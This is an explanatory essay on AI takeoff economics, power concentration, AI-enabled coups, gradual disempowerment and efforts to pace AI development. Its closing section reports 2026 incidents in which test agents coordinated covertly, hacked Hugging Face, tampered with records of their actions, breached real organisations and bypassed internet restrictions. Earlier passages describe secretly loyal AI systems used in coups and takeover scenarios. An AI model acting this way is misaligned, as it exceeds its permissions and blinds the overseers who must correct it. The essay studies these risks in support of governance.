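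Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a later model of the same loop with a fuller account of investment. Some of the chips train AI systems, and the rest run them as digital workers alongside people, buildings and natural resources. AI can do more tasks after a larger training run or with more computing power per task. An imaginary planner divides output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital to make people as well off as possible over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much computing power each stage of automation will need.

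During the transition, economic growth is between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Reaching 30% growth requires automating roughly 50–70% of tasks.

This seems to contradict Jones and Tonetti, who also include bottlenecks. Part of the difference is that GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6 rather than their 0.3. The rest comes mostly from how quickly the gains arrive. If 30% of the economy became free and nothing else changed, output would rise by roughly 73% with GATE's elasticity and 17% with Jones and Tonetti's. The table spreads these gains over different periods.

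| Elasticity of substitution | Added growth if it takes 3 years | Added growth if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (GATE) | 20% a year | 1.8% a year |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 5% a year | 0.5% a year |

People can therefore expect unusual growth despite tight bottlenecks if they think automation will be quick, or very little growth despite loose bottlenecks if they think it will be slow.

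GATE's rapid growth comes from enormous investment. In the default simulation, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so replacing their labour even slightly sooner would be worth a great deal. Actual investment was far lower. Potlogea and Ho offer several possible reasons, including regulation, taxes and the cost of automating physical work, but they can't say which matters most. They also consider the model's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

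They also tested the model with more cautious assumptions, in which AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers never find other jobs. Simulated growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. They conclude that it is hard to justify confidence either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

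Some of the remaining simplifications make GATE too cautious. According to the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), the model leaves out technological progress outside AI, mainly because including it could make output infinite. Other simplifications make it too optimistic. The model ignores shortages of training data, and it replaces competing firms with a single planner, so it can't give prices, wages or interest rates. It also assumes that enough computing power can automate any task and that software can replace a worker without a robot. Because GATE's figures for current investment are so far off, it is a poor guide to dates, but it is more useful for showing that ordinary economic assumptions can produce very fast growth once AI workers are cheap and plentiful.

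### Robots and factories that build more factories

Replacing physical workers requires robots, and building robots requires factories, metal and power. This creates a separate feedback loop, in which machines produce more machines. How quickly an industry can build a copy of itself limits the speed of this loop.

Korinek and Suh's model gives an idea of the pace. Once machines can do everything, long-run growth is

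(output per unit of capital − wear − impatience) / 2

"Impatience" is the rate at which people discount the future, and the 2 reflects how much they prefer smooth consumption to consuming less now and much more later. With output of 50 cents a year per dollar of capital, 10% annual wear and 4% impatience, growth is 18% a year and output doubles about every four years. This requires people to invest 56% of output. Going from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings, or almost 40 years at that pace.

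For output to double every year, each dollar of capital would have to produce about $1.53 a year. Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with capital worth 2.5 years of output, so each dollar of capital produces 40 cents a year. Capital would therefore have to become almost four times as productive. Hanson estimates that machine shops can reproduce their own machinery in one to three months, which suggests that parts of industry could grow much faster, but the slowest essential part would limit overall growth.

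At first, AI could speed this up without robots, by helping existing workers design better products and waste less machine time. The number of robots could initially grow faster than the economy as a whole, because companies could convert car factories to make them. Once companies ran out of factories to convert, robot production would depend on how quickly they could build new plants and their suppliers could expand.

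If AI can do all office work years before there are enough robots, the economy could spend those years in the situation described earlier, with physical work scarce and a great many office workers trying to move into it. Output growth would be limited, but the pressure on wages could already be severe.

### What sceptics expect

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplies the share of the economy that AI will affect by the average cost saving there. He estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of the economy. If costs in that part fall by about 14%, productivity rises by roughly 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Potlogea and Ho give his forecast for the gain in American GDP from AI,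 including the effect of extra investment, as less than 2% over ten years.

Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 points a year, about ten times his figure. The arithmetic was similar, so the size of the disagreement shows how little anyone knew about the inputs. Both figures concern the gradual use of AI over a decade, so neither is really a forecast of a takeoff. Acemoglu's method is reasonable for that purpose, but it is of little use for estimating the effects of AI that could do most tasks, because the answer depends almost entirely on the share of tasks one assumes.

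In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus checked whether economic data showed the signs he would expect if computers were about to cause explosive growth. Productivity growth should be speeding up, for instance, and capital should be earning a rising share of income. Most of his tests found no such signs. Where a trend was moving in the right direction, as capital's share was, he estimated that it would take about a century to reach the level explosive growth would require.

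In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. Most of that period came before modern AI, so something else probably explains much of the rise. Capital's share is also a doubtful test for a takeoff, because in Aghion and colleagues' simulation it stays near a third while machines take over almost every task.

A larger problem is that these tests may give no warning. Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which machines eventually do every task, one in which they never do the last 3%, and one in between. Under business as usual, growth in the three cases is indistinguishable for 75 years. Nordhaus's method is still useful for checking claims that an explosion has already begun, but it can't rule out a later one that depends on AI learning to do new tasks.

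### What the economy looked like by autumn 2026

The clearest change so far is in spending. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Not all of it is for AI, and even the total is less than 1% of world output. GATE's planner would spend more than 10% of world output on computing alone.

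Spending on AI raises GDP even if the AI turns out to be useless. Suppose an American company builds a data centre for $10 billion, of which $6 billion goes on imported chips. The other $4 billion, for construction and equipment, counts towards American GDP that year, and the chips count towards GDP in the countries that made them. The planned increase for the four companies, about $315 billion, is roughly 0.3% of world output. A modest rise in growth could therefore come entirely from building data centres, and it would end when construction stopped expanding.

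AI companies' revenue is better evidence, because customers are paying to use the systems. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, citing unnamed sources (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). In August, Reuters reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Both figures scale recent sales up to a full year, and neither company had confirmed them. Together they come to about 0.1% of world output. Revenue also doesn't measure extra production, since a customer who pays $1 million for AI might gain $5 million from it, or gain nothing and cancel next year.

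More firms are using AI, but many don't yet report any effect on profit. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a Census survey in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms may still be reorganising around the technology, or it may be less useful than they had hoped.

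Programming gives more direct evidence of weak links. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). The formula for combining tasks, with an elasticity of 0.5, reproduces the first two figures if writing code is about 36% of the work behind a release. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it. AI may take over more of those tasks, which would narrow the gap. The shortfall in downloads is harder to dismiss, because a program nobody wants adds very little to output, however cheap it was to make.

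There is no sign yet of the general collapse in pay that Korinek and Suh describe, but young workers in some occupations seem to be doing worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. AI may be doing the routine work that firms used to give beginners while complementing the experienced people who check it. Higher interest rates and a correction after heavy hiring in technology could also explain some of the gap. If AI is the main cause, the gap should spread to older workers as AI systems become able to do more of the work that now requires experience.

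## Who would hold power as a takeoff went on?

People whose work is needed have some leverage over their employers and governments, and they could lose it if AI does the work instead. But much of the argument about power in a takeoff has been about whether one group or one machine could become so much more capable than the rest that nobody could stop it. Hanson and Yudkowsky spent most of their 2008 debate on this question.

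### One winner or many

Yudkowsky expects a single AI system to improve itself until the rest of the world can't compete with it. In comments reprinted in his book with Hanson, he explains why Engelbart's tool-building team never took over anything. He points to what he calls recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or a change in its own design. Engelbart's engineers used the mouse they had invented, but it didn't change their brains. An AI that rewrites its own software changes the mind that will do the next rewrite. If each rewrite also makes the next one easier, a small lead keeps growing.

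He also objects to Hanson's choice of precedents. He would compare AI with the first animal brains and the first human brains, and says that farming "sets too low a standard".

Yudkowsky's argument is weakest where it moves from a large change to a single owner. Farming transformed the world without making one tribe its ruler. An AI company's feedback loop also depends on chips, experiments and training runs that take months, whereas a program that rewrites itself could skip most of that. His conclusion requires the fast, self-contained part of the loop to be enough by itself.

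Hanson's best evidence is that such a thing has rarely happened. Tools often help improve other tools, but he counts at most three times in human history when this changed the growth rate of the world economy. Small teams have sometimes gained great power suddenly, but he can't recall one that did it by rapidly improving its own tools. Early life seems to have wiped out every other form of life on Earth, but he thinks leads have shrunk since then because information leaks more easily. AI companies today buy similar chips and hire one another's staff, which fits his account well.

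He is less convincing on recursivity. He replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea, and that he didn't see why AI systems would build on past wins more than human teams do. One reason AI systems would is that a human researcher who knows the leader's methods can take a job with a rival. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer methods would leak this way, because a rival would have to steal the systems.

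How much competitors share also depends on what they expect to gain. Yudkowsky points out that they share more when they have similar values and expect rewards to increase gradually with success, as Engelbart and his fellow scientists did. Competitors who think the first to finish gets everything will keep secrets, which makes a single winner more likely.

Even if Hanson is right, power could end up concentrated in a very small group. According to his list of conditions, having more competitors narrows the gap between the best and the second best but widens the gap between the best and the average. For example, five companies could stay within weeks of one another while everyone else fell years behind.

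### How a gradual takeoff could still produce one winner

A group with a decisive strategic advantage could gain lasting control over all others, but it might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or it might try and fail.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a gradual takeoff could also give someone such an advantage, though many people think only a sudden one could. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's view that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to take over the world.

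His argument starts with weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later designs soon made the steamships obsolete too. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. None could do so because no country got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries. But if everything moved 10 times faster, a three-year lead might be enough, and at 100 times faster, a lead of about four months might be. Technology projects sometimes have leads like that. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

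The value of a lead depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every *T* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as its closest rival.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.07-fold |
| 1 year | 1.4-fold |
| 131 days | 2.6-fold |
| 1 month | 64-fold |

METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 131 days. At that pace, a company six months ahead has a better product. If capability doubled every month and the lead was still six months, the company's AI would be 64 times as capable as its rivals'.

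Kokotajlo later decided that he had been wrong about this condition. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A leader with ten secret ideas is a year ahead of rivals who find ten new ideas a year, but only about five weeks ahead if those rivals speed up to a hundred a year.

He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Public research, which helps everyone, is like a strong wind behind both cars. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the leader still gains a little distance, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

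In the table, progress becomes 60 times as fast when the doubling time falls from five years to one month. If the six-month lead shrinks by the same factor, to three days, the leader's advantage is still only 1.07-fold. The same starting lead could therefore give a 1.07-fold or a 64-fold advantage, depending on how much of the acceleration comes from the leader's private work.

Kokotajlo concluded that widely shared progress works strongly against a decisive strategic advantage, nearly the opposite of his original conclusion. But he still thinks one is possible, and that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company to gain it. Automated AI research could give one company that large a share, because a company whose AI systems did most of its research would rely less on what others published.

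He also expects leaks to speed up less than research does. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. Britain had to guard a whole economy for decades, whereas an AI project might have to guard one organisation for a few years. To keep its inventions secret, the project would have to rely on investors' or taxpayers' money while its rivals earned revenue by selling theirs.

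In his 2019 scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and stop releasing their discoveries. One company's lead falls from a year to six months, which he compares to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But with a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, a six-month lead would be equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. To match the 30-year lead he started with, progress would have to be 60 times as fast.

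The other projects might also form a coalition against the leader. Kokotajlo thinks sharing secret research would be harder for them than imposing a trade embargo. He adds that a successful coalition would in effect be another project, controlled by only a few people.

Christiano agrees that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo answers in his review that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than war, probably after AI systems have already taken over the company.

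### How large are the leads now?

Public leads in AI capability are short. On 7 September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first at 53. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month it led the index at 58. The two earlier models had come out at the beginning of September, so they led for about three weeks.

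The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a company with a six-month lead would score roughly seven points higher than its nearest rival.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. SiliconANGLE reported in September that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the best of them by the company's own account, scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index. That was about seven points below the models that had led at the start of the month and 12 below Opus 5.5. Points on the two indexes aren't interchangeable, so this gap can't be converted into a lag in months. Even so, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, writes in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that open models are improving so steadily that companies won't always be able to block access to dangerous knowledge.

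These rankings leave out systems that companies haven't released. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. A week earlier, Reuters had reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal safety test results. A company's best private system may be well ahead of anything the public can test. But its rivals also hold systems back, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap between companies' best private systems is larger or smaller than the gap between their public ones.

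At today's pace, even a hidden six-month lead would be far from a decisive strategic advantage. The same lead would matter much more if the doubling time fell to a month or two and the leader kept its research private.

Companies could gain considerable power. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, imagines a few firms in the United States and China controlling much of the world's cognitive labour. They could punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, which would be like a national strike. Carvalho notes that this power depends on how easily others can catch up with the best models. A country with a slightly worse open model and enough chips to run it would have much less to fear.

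### Seizing a state with AI labour

A group that wants to control one country needs a much smaller lead. It has to overcome only that country's army, courts and voters, and it may already command some of them. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

Coups normally need the help of many people, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, but elite troops did not carry out the planned assault on the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. AI workers could remove this check by replacing the people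 who might refuse.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of government might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him, defending each replacement as a way to save money. The leaders of an AI company might secretly train their systems to be loyal to them, then sell them to an army whose tests don't detect the loyalty. Or a few insiders might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning until they were strong enough to act. Shulman's state project, with its loyal copies of a few scanned people, is a version of the same idea that uses emulations.

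Only the insiders with exclusive access would need more capable AI than everyone else. A president who automated the army could stage a coup with the same systems that every other country had, so close competition between AI companies would do little to prevent this.

A seizure of power might not look like a coup at first. Barak worries about AI tax officials who would never leak, resign or blow the whistle when told to go after a government's opponents. He also thinks legislatures and courts have been slower than the executive to adapt to AI, so they might be unable to restrain a government that moves at AI speed.

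One objection is that AI systems could refuse to help. Anthropic's published principles for Claude include a section on avoiding problematic concentrations of power. Barak supports the aim but thinks relying on an AI's character is "doomed to fail". Unlike a human official, who can go home, talk to the neighbours and read the news, an AI in a classified facility may see only its own task, and so may not be able to tell that it is part of a power grab. Armies will also want systems that follow clear, predictable rules, so developers will be under pressure to supply versions that refuse less. And Barak doesn't want AI systems to be independent enough to leak secrets whenever they disapprove of a policy.

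A better objection is that replacing soldiers with robots would take time. Armies buy equipment slowly, and until somebody has built enough robots, the plotters still need people with guns. But surveillance, hacking and administration don't need robots, so a government could become much harder to remove before it had automated its army.

The plotters would also have to trust their AI. If its goals differed from theirs, it might keep the power it had seized for them, and they would already have dismissed the people who could have stopped it. Careful plotters should worry about this risk, though it does little to reassure anyone else.

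Nobody has yet used AI workers to carry out a coup, so the argument that someone could is based on reasoning about why past coups failed. That reasoning seems sound. Armies already want autonomous weapons and governments already want cheaper administration, so much of what a plotter would need could be in place before anyone planned a coup.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anybody seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems have also always depended on human work, so it is easy to overlook that this dependence gives firms and governments a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

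In the United States, labour earns about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI raised total income tenfold while wages stayed the same, workers who had earned $60 of every $100 would earn $60 of every $1,000. Nobody would be poorer, but labour's share would fall from 60% to 6%, and a general strike could directly threaten a much smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in a very rich economy.

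Competition pushes firms and countries to hand decisions to AI. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officers may fall behind its rivals. People also have less reason to spend years learning a skill if they expect AI to replace it, so human ability may decline before AI has fully caught up. Carvalho thinks this could lead to a collapse in human productivity. This argument doesn't depend on a few companies dominating AI, so even very close competition among AI companies wouldn't prevent the collapse.

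Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to die out. AI systems could sustain such a belief without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and users could easily prompt even another company's model to behave like Sydney.

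For states, the main historical analogy is with countries that live on oil revenue. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. The political scientist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers who needed taxes and soldiers had to give their subjects more of a say. Carvalho suggests the samurai as another example. Once conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat the best swordsmen in Japan, the samurai soon lost their position in society.

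Norway is an exception to the oil analogy. It was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so democratic institutions may survive a change in where the state's money comes from if they are already strong enough. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in its army, so it is only a partial test.

One objection is that healthy institutions could correct the others. For example, voters could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would move the problem to the state, because people would depend on it for their income while it no longer depended on them for revenue. Companies that profit from replacing workers could also spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising. These arguments show that redistribution isn't enough on its own, though voters might still prevail.

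Barak expects them to win as long as democracy lasts. He notes that few politicians in either American party are committed to completely free markets, and that dislike of AI unites voters on both sides. He argues that the government would have to respond if AI hurt most voters economically.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes it worse, and leave out the conflict and collective action that could slow or reverse it. The expectation of powerful AI could cause mass unrest before such AI exists, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that ruins it. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a social singularity.

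He is right that a smooth slide is unlikely, but people may not act until late. In a 2023 Pew survey cited by Carvalho, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. Conflict might not restore people's influence, either. A strike that could halt a country when workers earn 60% of its income might not when they earn 6%, so resistance would be most effective before most people had felt much harm.

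## How could governments, voters and companies change the course of a takeoff?

Governments affect the speed of a takeoff when they decide who may buy advanced chips, whether a data centre gets its power line and, potentially, whether a company may train its next system. Rivalry between companies and between states pushes them to move faster. Limits on chips, electricity and land can slow AI development, and so can public anger over lost jobs or accidents. Rivals can also agree to slow down, but each will want a way to check that the others have done so.

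### Why rivals race when they would rather pause

Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to keep training more capable systems or to pause for a year and improve safety. The invented figures below show what each outcome is worth to a company, after allowing for the risk of an accident.

| | Company B pauses | Company B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company A pauses | 45 each | A gets 8, B gets 68 |
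| Company A continues | A gets 68, B gets 8 | 30 each |

Company A does better by continuing whether B pauses or continues. It gets 68 rather than 45 if B pauses, and 30 rather than 8 if B continues. B is in the same position, so both continue and get 30, although both would prefer the 45 they would get by pausing together. If they thought AI was so dangerous that racing ahead alone was worth only 40, each would rather pause as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

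In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, a change that fits the table. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Chan and colleagues warn that states might also attack a rival before an intelligence explosion could turn its modest military lead into a decisive one. In the race between the United States and China, *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. The United States would still lose some of its lead, but less than if Chinese companies made all their own discoveries.

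### Control of chips, power and land

In *Import AI 473*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a research agenda on "pacing", or deliberately controlling the speed of AI progress. The agenda separates things that only one user can have at a time, such as chips and researchers' hours, from things that anyone can copy, such as algorithms and trained models. Governments can count chips, tax them or cut off the supply, but they can do very little about algorithms or models that have already leaked.

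Suppose better algorithms and extra chips each triple a company's effective computing power every year, so that it grows ninefold a year. If a government stopped the supply of new chips, growth would fall to threefold a year, and reaching any given level would take twice as long. The slowdown could be greater, because many past improvements in algorithms helped only at larger scale.

Local limits on power and land are weaker. If one American state stopped approving grid connections for new data centres, existing sites there would keep running and developers could apply elsewhere. AI development would slow only if other locations were full or took longer to connect. The research agenda also finds that chip and cloud companies would lose the most from a slowdown, so we should expect them to lobby against one.

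### Accidents, jobs and changing majorities

In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht compares AI today with nuclear power in the mid-1950s. The scientists who built the first reactors would have been surprised to learn how little of the world's energy nuclear power supplies now. Leicht blames politics, and thinks it could hold AI back just as much at three stages: while companies are building it, while it spreads through their own country, and while it spreads abroad.

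While companies are building AI, they depend on governments for permits and energy, and they can lose political support. Leicht thinks American technology leaders have tied themselves too closely to one party, so the other may take revenge when it returns to power. An accident could also end political support. He notes that the growth of American nuclear power stalled after Three Mile Island and that Chernobyl made the Soviet Union wary, although both countries badly wanted the technology. A war could also divert money and electricity to more immediate needs.

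Leicht expects workers to fight AI once it starts replacing them, as American dockworkers fought automated ports. The dockworkers' union won, even though automation promised wider gains and foreign rivals already had it. Office workers are richer, more numerous and more visible than dockworkers, and people who keep their jobs may also fear so much change. Leicht argues that even someone who only wanted AI to spread quickly should offer displaced workers more than vague gains for the economy.

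The last stage could be the most violent. If the United States and China keep their best models and chips for themselves, other countries may expect to lose their livelihoods and their security. Some would submit to one of the great powers, and others might try sabotage or war. Leicht cites two precedents: Germany in 1914, which feared Russia's growing army, and Israel in 1967, which feared Egypt's.

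His comparison with nuclear power is weaker than it looks. American utilities had already cut back reactor orders before Three Mile Island, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The dockworkers also had unusual leverage because they could stop a country's trade by walking out, whereas programmers can vote but don't control anything as easy to shut down as a port.

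A larger problem is that Leicht's account works best for a gradual takeoff, in which people lose their jobs while AI is still improving at a manageable pace. If AI companies automate their own research first, capability could rise very quickly before most voters notice any effect on their work. He also gives no probabilities, and he allows for so many reactions, from mild grumbling to revolution, that almost any outcome would fit his account.

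Public anger may not slow AI much even when it comes. Clark reports that the Center for Shared AI Prosperity polled 56,000 Americans on 79 policies. The most popular were more apprenticeships, at +66, and compulsory severance pay for workers whose jobs are automated, at +63. Universal basic income scored −33. A politician could follow this poll closely and still leave AI companies free to train whatever they liked. Severance pay would make replacing workers more expensive, but it would affect the use of AI more than its development.

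### Would a ban create a black market?

Hanson doubts that governments could hold back machine workers for long. In IEEE Spectrum he argues that cheap robots, by which he mainly means emulations, would be so valuable that a ban would lead to a "sprawling, unruly black market" unless enforcement was global and draconian. He writes that modest enforcement could maintain only modest restrictions.

Suppose an illegal emulation costs $1.10 an hour and replaces a human who earns $20. Over 2,000 hours a year, the employer saves about $38,000. If inspectors catch one offender in ten each year, the fine has to exceed about $380,000 per worker to make breaking the law unprofitable. As computers get cheaper, the saving approaches the whole human wage. Emulations are also much easier to hide than a factory, because they are only files.

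Even weaker restrictions would face the same pressure. Hanson told Gizmodo that minimum wage laws could raise emulations' pay, but he expected such laws to put the places that passed them at a disadvantage. His scenario in *The Age of Em* assumes that societies mostly fail to prevent changes many people would deplore, as Caplan points out in his Econlib review (2016).

There is already a grey market in AI. Clark reports that the start-up 10a Labs found 3,471 collections of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI systems. People had removed the safety restrictions from models that anyone can download, and others had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times. This supports Hanson's argument about the use of AI, but training a leading model is harder to hide. It takes a huge number of chips in buildings that draw as much power as a town, and a government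 could find those buildings even if it missed many illegal users.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) also argues that delay can make matters worse. If voters reacted against competition from "machine-people" and one country banned emulation, another would eventually develop it. Meanwhile computers would keep improving, so the transition would be more sudden and the first few people scanned would have a larger advantage over everyone else. He would rather let emulations work, tax them and compensate people who lose their wages, although he admits that political systems often fail to make such deals.

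His point about suddenness depends on what a government pauses. Suppose it bans large training runs for two years, during which chip prices halve and algorithms keep improving threefold a year. When the ban ends, the same money buys 18 times as much effective computing power. If the ban also stops work on algorithms, the increase is only twofold, but that work is much harder to police than training runs.

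### Agreements and how to check them

In the two-company example, an agreement to pause is worth 45 to each company. A company that cheats gets 68 if nobody notices, and 30 if its rival finds out immediately and starts training again. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of immediate discovery is above about 61%, so inspectors can deter it even if they miss some cases, as long as they usually catch it quickly.

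Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's AI. The AI Futures Project begins with rules for American companies, which could later become part of an international agreement. It proposes four kinds of rule:

- A temporary pause would require companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
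- A milder version would reserve perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capability.
- Companies could use AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum.

Auditors with the same access as employees could check how a company divides its computing power, but they would find it much harder to tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish most of the results and code from their safety allocation. If a company used that allocation to improve its products, its rivals could copy the discoveries.

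The nine-month rule would have the greatest effect in a fast takeoff. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 131 days. At that rate, a model nine months behind the newest can complete tasks about a quarter as long. If the length doubled every month, the older model could complete tasks only about 1/500 as long. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate should therefore find this rule easy to accept.

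A limit on risk comes closest to what the AI Futures Project wants, but it depends on trustworthy assessors and governments. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. By contrast, a fixed share of computing power applies to everyone equally.

Hanson is sceptical of any overall deal to manage the change to a robot economy. Overcoming Bias' *Robot Econ Primer* points out that nobody paid off foragers to permit farming, or farmers to permit industry, and predicts that this change will also be too big, broad and fast for such a deal. But an agreement between governments and the few companies that train the most capable AI systems would need far fewer parties than a deal over farming, which spread through countless separate communities.

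### What happened in 2026

In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

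By then an accident had already happened, after OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents separate cybersecurity tests. Chan and colleagues describe how agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, hacked into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

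Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

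On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*.

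OpenAI then paused again. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company was pausing all other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

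On 25 September the United States announced regular talks with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

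| Step | What was binding | How long it lasted | Measurable slowdown by early October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing | A single request | None |
| OpenAI's August pause | The company's own decision | Two weeks; one large run waited until 28 August | A late training run, but no visible effect on capability trends |
| Anthropic's pause | The company's own decision | Several weeks | None visible |
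| Amodei's proposal | Two companies' promises to admit evaluators | No end date | None |
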